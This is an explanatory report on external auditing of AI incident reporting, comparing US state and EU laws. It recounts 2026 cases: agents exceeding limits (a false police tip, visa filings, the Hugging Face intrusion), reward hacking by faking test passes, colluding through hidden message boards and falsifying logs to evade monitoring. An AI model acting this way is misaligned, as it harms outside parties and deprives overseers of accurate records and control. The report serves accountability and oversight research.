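# External auditing of AI incident reporting: who audits, how independently, and what is published

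## What is an external audit of AI incident reporting?

In an external audit of AI incident reporting, a body outside an AI company checks whether the company's reports about its own incidents are complete, accurate and timely. The auditor compares the reports with stated criteria, which may come from a law, an industry code or the company's own policy. The familiar model is financial auditing, in which managers draw up the accounts and an outside firm checks them against accounting standards and the underlying records.

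In the second half of 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, disclosed embarrassing problems with their own systems. Most involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through a browser or other tools with little human supervision. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. The executive thinks the real number is probably above 80. That estimate deserves some caution because Mitiga sells security services, but outsiders have no good way to check either figure.

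The developer knows most about an incident and also decides whether anyone else hears of it. It holds the transcripts (the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did), chooses how hard to search them, and judges which findings deserve a report. It also has reasons to keep quiet. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find this as valuable as a safety researcher would. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that publishes ten unflattering cases had ten or two hundred.

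Public databases of AI incidents cannot show whether reporting is complete, because they rely on news coverage and miss incidents that never reached the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate risk disclosures, acknowledges this limitation in its own data. Criminologists call offences that never enter the statistics the "dark figure" of crime, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI.

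### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance describes these ideas more precisely for incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. The agencies write "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI".

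According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The policies and controls are those the operator uses to set the task's scope or to keep humans in charge of it. A control near-miss is an event that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

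An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling an agent to send its user's files to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent complies, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count the prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The event would be a control incident if the agent sent the files without anyone prompting it to.

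The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised. The event still looks like a control incident because the definition does not require an effect on anyone outside the developer.

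Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead define incidents by their effects, counting both harm events, which caused real-world harm, and near misses, which could have but did not. A model that breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing has had a near miss under this definition, but a control incident under the agencies' definition. An auditor must therefore choose a definition before counting incidents, because different definitions will produce different counts from the same records.

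Wei and Heim's main contribution is a framework, drawn from nine safety-critical industries, of seven choices facing anyone who designs a reporting system:

- the goal of the system
- who reports, and to whom
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security)
- how close to harm an event must come before it counts
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who may learn the reporter's identity
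- what the recipient does once a report arrives

Audit appears under the last of these, alongside information sharing, public disclosure and regulatory action. That placement is too narrow for an audit of completeness, because an auditor who starts from the reports received will miss events that nobody reported. Wei and Heim also observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering what went wrong. The same conflict affects audits of incident reports.

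### The reporting chain

Several steps lie between an event and a useful report, and an incident can drop out at almost any of them.

1. The event occurs.
2. A person or an automated monitor detects it. The failure here is that nobody ever notices.
3. Staff log it as a possible incident. The failure is an engineer who sees odd behaviour, repairs the test and moves on.
4. Someone judges whether it is a reportable incident, one that a law, code or company policy requires the developer to disclose. The failure is a wrong "no".
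5. The company reports it to an authority, to the people affected or to the public. The report may come late, or leave out something that matters.
6. The company follows up by finding the cause, fixing it and checking the fix. The failure is that nothing changes.

Logging, in the third step, means entering the incident in a register. An automatic transcript of an agent's actions that nobody has read is not a log entry in this sense. On the last step, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident information does not reduce risk by itself; someone has to analyse it.

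*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar funnel for public databases, running from detection through recording and disclosure to capture by the database, and notes that biases at the different stages multiply. The same arithmetic governs completeness, the share of reportable incidents that a company in fact reported:

completeness = P(detected) × P(logged, if detected) × P(judged reportable, if logged) × P(reported, if judged reportable)

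If each of the four steps loses only one in five of the incidents that reach it, completeness is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Completeness also cannot exceed the share of incidents detected in the first step. If a company's monitors catch one reportable incident in ten, its completeness is at most 10%, even if it reports every case on its list. An auditor who samples only from that list tests the later steps but not the first.

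Other industries have estimated what share of incidents gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported through the Federal Aviation Administration's systems. Aviation has an advantage because many people see the same event. At least ten other systems supplied reports alongside the main one, and air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7%. When an AI agent misbehaves in a test, the only record may be on the developer's own server.

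### The Philadelphia police tip

One of Anthropic's cases went through the whole chain in public. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It left the name and contact fields blank. The site flagged the tip as spam, and the tip never reached homicide investigators. An auditor would first ask how many pages the process visited, how many forms the model submitted, and whether anyone has checked the other submissions.

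Anthropic told the police that it found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic had been reviewing transcripts since 23 July, five days after the tip, when it began a search following OpenAI's disclosure that its models had got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The search first covered more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and later grew to 481 million transcripts, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In a passage of its October report reproduced in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic explains that after widening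 the review beyond cybersecurity tests, it looked first for incidents as severe as those it had already reported and only then for milder ones. That order is defensible, but an auditor would still ask why no monitor raised an alarm on the night of the tip and how many similar cases the search misses.

At the logging step, the auditor wants the original transcript, the date of the register entry, and a record from outside the company to compare them with. Such a record exists in this case. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported for the Associated Press that the police knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's own records. The department had held the evidence for 81 days with no means of recognising it. Original records are especially important in such cases because rerunning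 the system proves little, as AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem for forensic work came up at a NIST workshop.

Whether the tip was reportable is the hardest question of the six. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH. Still, I think most operators would agree that an invented witness statement to the police crosses an implicit limit that nobody would have thought to write down, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised communications with outside parties. A sceptic could argue that the model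 did its job, because the operator asked for example tasks on the page and the obvious task on a tip page is to send a tip. Whether the incident was "significant" is more open to dispute, since Anthropic judged that its October cases had had minimal real-world impact. The company could not have used the federal definition, because the agencies published it a week after Anthropic's report. The auditor would therefore ask which written test the company did use, who applied it, and which similar cases were judged not reportable.

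The police department says Anthropic notified it on 7 October. The Japanese trade site ITmedia, in *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, gives the date as 8 October, after the company had finished its technical checks. An auditor could easily resolve this minor discrepancy by looking at the message. The content of the public report matters more. According to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic published the report on 9 October without naming the outside bodies involved, which it said was at the request of some of them. The police had identified themselves in a press release that morning. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. That complaint combines 72 days in which the company did not know about the incident with about nine in which it did. Better monitoring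 would shorten the first period. The second depends on how quickly people decide to report, so an auditor would want to see what they did during those nine days.

According to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*, Anthropic followed up by stopping the testing process, adding a validation step for future tests and meeting the police on 8 October. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that the company tried its new protective measures on the reported cases and that they blocked every one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company already knew about those cases. An auditor would want to test the measures on unfamiliar cases, and to return some months later to check on what grounds the company restored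 internet access.

### Audit, investigation, evaluation and inspection

An incident investigation examines what happened in one event and why. Anthropic conducted one after its models entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under test conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports such evaluations, including tests of the model's safety when working autonomously. The evaluations date from nine months before the model wrote to the Philadelphia police.

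In an internal audit, the company's own staff check whether its procedures work and its records are complete. Anthropic's transcript review comes close to one, since employees searched old records for cases the company had missed.

Regulators carry out inspections under legal powers to enter sites, demand documents and begin enforcement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

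An external audit examines the reporting system itself and is done by people who do not answer to the company's management. In the Philadelphia case, the external auditor would check whether Anthropic's October report included every comparable case and dated each one correctly, rather than investigate why the model invented a witness. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' voluntary guidance already recommends part of this work, advising organisations to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess their protocols for detecting incidents.

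## What must AI developers report now, and who checks the reports?

Laws in California and the European Union require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and laws in New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. So far the public has learned very little through these laws. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that people heard of the recent incidents from developers' own announcements, independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that rogue agents had broken into. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide what to report, when and how.

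### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), or their modification or removal, if death or bodily injury results
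- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of the listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

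These thresholds are high. If a thief copied a model's weights, the first clause would require the developer to report it only if somebody was hurt. Oddly, the Act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition that also counts property damage from stolen weights. An employee's job may therefore include managing the risk of incidents that the employer does not have to report.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring can fail to notice an incident for months and still report it on time. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip in Philadelphia and about nine more to tell the police. The tip did not count as a critical safety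 incident, but if it had, a report to the state on the day Anthropic told the police would have been about six days ahead of the deadline.

The state also receives little information. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, which could be one paragraph. SB 53 does not require transcripts, an analysis of causes or an account of what the company fixed, and a developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to. Officials can check whether such a summary is consistent but not whether it is true, because SB 53 gives them no power to inspect records or question staff.

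The public gets even less information. The Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, on the ground that they could contain information that threatens public safety. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

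### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions over five days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No law required OpenAI to report the attack to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

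The statute's first three clauses require injury, death or harm connected with a catastrophe, and Hugging Face reported nothing of the kind. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be linked to cybersecurity tests.

The fourth clause, on deception, is harder to rule out. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and this looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but that exemption may not apply because this test was designed to measure whether agents could exploit software flaws. The clause also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the Act provides no way to measure it. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. The office might well have reached the same answer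 if it had seen the logs, but SB 53 gave it no right to ask for them.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some threshold is reasonable, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But that argument gives less support to this threshold, since if an event must injure someone before it counts, the state learns about the accident but not the earlier warnings. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

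OpenAI has also asked for a broader law, although its leaders opposed a stricter California bill in 2024. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack closely matches that description, but the Philadelphia tip would be a poor match because the model filled in a form without bypassing any security controls.

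GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the European authorities of the attack. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act's definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

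The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Commitment 9 replaces "undue delay" with deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Further reports follow until the company resolves the incident. The Hugging Face attack fits the cybersecurity category far better than it fits anything in SB 53. But OpenAI may have notified an authority as a precaution, so the notification doesn't show that it accepted a legal duty to report.

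### How the four laws compare

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the Act close to California's law, but it keeps a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports contain the same four items as California's, including the "short and plain statement", as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The attorney general enforces the Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Hochul's office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

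New York's law may prove stricter in practice than its text. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. The office has not started work, but it might use its rules to ask for more evidence than a short statement.

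Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. Governor Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, the bill as passed requires incident reports within 72 hours, or within 24 if the risk is imminent. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

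| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits start 1 January 2028 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident: mostly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception of the developer | Critical safety incident, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Critical safety incident | Serious incident; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
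| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent risk | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the Code |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **What becomes public** | Safety frameworks and model reports; from 2027, yearly anonymised incident data | Safety frameworks and model reports | Summary of each yearly audit, from 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |
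| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Power to verify** | Review of the reports received; no inspections | Rulemaking and enforcement powers | Yearly independent audit | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |

The EU has the strongest legal tools of the four. The Commission can ask a developer for documents, examine the model and fine the company if it refuses. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum EU fine is at least fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation. But these powers are meant for cases where officials have some reason to investigate. GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share the lessons with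 one another.

Illinois requires an audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the state the full report on request. Large developers must begin these audits on 1 January 2028, a year after the reporting duty starts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first year of incident reports will therefore arrive without an outside audit.

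The audit is also limited to whether a developer follows its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it must publish, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If the framework promises a daily search of all agent transcripts for control incidents, the auditor can check that the search took place. If it promises only that staff will "monitor for significant anomalies", almost any effort will pass.

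### California's rules for auditors

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers' safety practices, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can test that claim now, but the audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to examine its safety practices.

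On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills that set rules for auditors of AI systems but do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so an audit of a developer's reporting under SB 53 seems to qualify. The auditor's report must state the audit's scope, its results with supporting documents, its limitations, and how the company should remedy any deficiencies. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years.

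The second, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations". In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. If a developer hires one, the audit becomes "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. This legal benefit gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it may also encourage them to choose an audit mainly for how it will look to a judge.

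Newsom then brought the timetable forward. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, directed the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to open the auditor register by 1 December 2027. It also called for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that developers had recently reported.

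The advice arrived in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals for wider incident reporting, mandatory outside verification throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that the proposals would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and would license auditors. None of this is law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento.

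The wider definition of a reportable incident matters more than a shorter deadline. The Hugging Face attack was not reportable in California at all, so a deadline shorter than 15 days would not have required anyone to report it.

### Voluntary commitments

Before the incidents of 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about three things: exploitable flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, attempts to gain access to or manipulate frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that details of how the companies used the agreement were unclear. An agent that attacks someone else's server on its own initiative does not clearly fit any of these categories, because the second concerns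 people attacking models, though it might count as evidence of a dangerous capability.

OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September 2026, and its first disclosures under it covered six cases. The framework has three tracks, with targets of 6 and 12 business days. These come to at least 8 and 16 calendar days, so the slower target is slightly longer than the statutory limit in California's SB 53. OpenAI decides whether to disclose, and it faces no fine for missing a target. But the framework covers incidents that SB 53 does not, and outsiders learn more from a voluntary report of a minor incident than from a mandatory regime under which no incident qualifies.

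Readers can learn little from six disclosed cases without knowing how many events OpenAI considered. A published policy helps, even if it is voluntary, because an auditor can test the disclosures against it. The auditor could apply the framework's wording to each event in the internal register and check whether the disclosed cases are the ones the framework calls for.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes a layer of external auditors. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for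 hiring auditors. An auditor who signs a contract in December may therefore have to agree its scope with the client before the standards are set.

After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the same White House task force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer recounts that it then assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should notify the government of breaches and similar events. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the legal basis for this demand is weaker than the word "must" implies. The process is meant to inform officials, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the public would see the reports.

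The day after that assignment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents. It defines incidents more broadly than any of the other documents, including the binding laws, because it covers near misses and incidents that hurt nobody. But developers can ignore the guidance, including its advice on outside auditors, without consequence.

SB 53 could, in principle, make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses the alternative violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow it. The October guidance would first have to meet both conditions,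 and a developer would have to choose it over state rules that require much less.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add an annual independent audit and a federal duty to report incidents, with obligations that depend on a developer's size category. If it passed, the same clause in SB 53 would let California accept compliance with the federal rules in place of its own, even if the state never received the reports.

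### Which regimes test whether reports are complete?

No regime in force in December 2026 routinely checks whether developers report every incident they are required to. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports developers send. If it receives none for a year, it cannot tell whether there were no critical safety incidents or a company missed or misjudged one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Employees and members of the public can also report incidents, which gives the state some independent information, but only about events that someone noticed and chose to report.

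The European Commission could check whether a developer's reports are complete by demanding the developer's internal records and comparing the two. The law permits this check but sets no schedule for it. New York's new office might gain a similar role through its rules.

Illinois will come closest to external auditing of incident reporting. Under its law, auditors will examine large developers every year from 2028. If a company's framework describes how it identifies critical safety incidents, as California's law already requires, the auditors can test whether the company does what it describes. They could check a sample of transcripts for incidents missing from the company's register. Because the law focuses on each company's own framework, it is unclear whether they will. Even a perfect result would cover only incidents severe enough to meet the statutory definition, which would exclude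 nearly all the AI incidents that made the news in 2026.

An auditor also needs records to examine. SB 53 requires developers who redact a published document to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it has no rule about keeping transcripts of agents' actions. GovAI recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, a company could routinely delete old transcripts before an auditor needs them.

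A lawsuit has provided the closest thing so far to a test of whether a developer's incident reports are complete. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the incidents it knew about.

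No court has tested the allegation. Most of the 80 were probably not reportable under any law, so they do not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. The figure is also not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

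Bonta's case relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation. The investigation behind the case followed an incident that Hugging Face, the victim, had made public on 16 July.

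## What did outside reviews of AI incidents in 2026 establish, and on what terms?

No law gave outsiders the right to examine OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Those who did were invited by OpenAI and agreed on terms with the company. The same is true of the outsiders who later reviewed Anthropic and of those who returned to OpenAI. None of them was assigned to check whether a developer had reported all its incidents, though parts of their work came close to that.

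### The METR and Redwood review

Three people reviewed the Hugging Face attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, and again on 5–6 and 15–16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

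The agreement confined the review to seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in METR's proposal for independent incident investigations, published on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The agreement left out three other questions that METR had wanted investigators to ask: whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern (the most important of the three for completeness), whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. To answer such questions, METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's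 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

OpenAI also chose the dates the review formally covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May. It also excluded most of what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems, which they continued to compromise after 13 July. OpenAI's reason for the end date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That is reasonable for a study of one attack, and three people with six days could hardly have covered everything. But the reviewers could not examine whether the agents had attacked anyone else, and they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation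 or planned fixes.

The reviewers also could not run the model used by most of the agents in the attack. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after an attack on another company, but it meant that the reviewers could not test whether slightly different instructions changed the model's behavior.

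OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it sent comments or redactions on four successive drafts. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The reviewers state on the first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers cannot check this, but the reviewers could not honestly have said it if OpenAI had removed something important without the text noting it.

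More troublingly, METR acknowledges in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is candid, but readers cannot tell which sentences were softened as a result.

### What the outsiders added

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them. The reviewers concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and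 less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently all in small trials.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It runs to 38 pages, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), against METR's 91, but it covers a longer period and tells readers more about what people at the company noticed. OpenAI gives these dates:

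- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents reached the public internet the next day.
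- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The outside reviews mainly contributed evidence about the agents themselves. The essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees. METR's report quotes the models at length, so readers can judge its interpretation for themselves. OpenAI's introduction calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests, but much of the reasoning METR quotes comes from agents that had concluded their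 tests were unsolvable and wanted to fake a pass.

For an audit of incident reporting, OpenAI's dates are more useful than the agents' motives. The 27 June alert is a good example of a company detecting an incident and then misjudging it. The reviewers had no authority to verify these dates. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the public still relies mostly on the company's own account of how it handled the early warnings.

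### How complete was the evidence?

The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the reviewers did not know how much they were missing. OpenAI also gave them the contents of the agents' main message board, which they could compare with the transcripts. Every message on the board had an author whose transcript should have been in the set.

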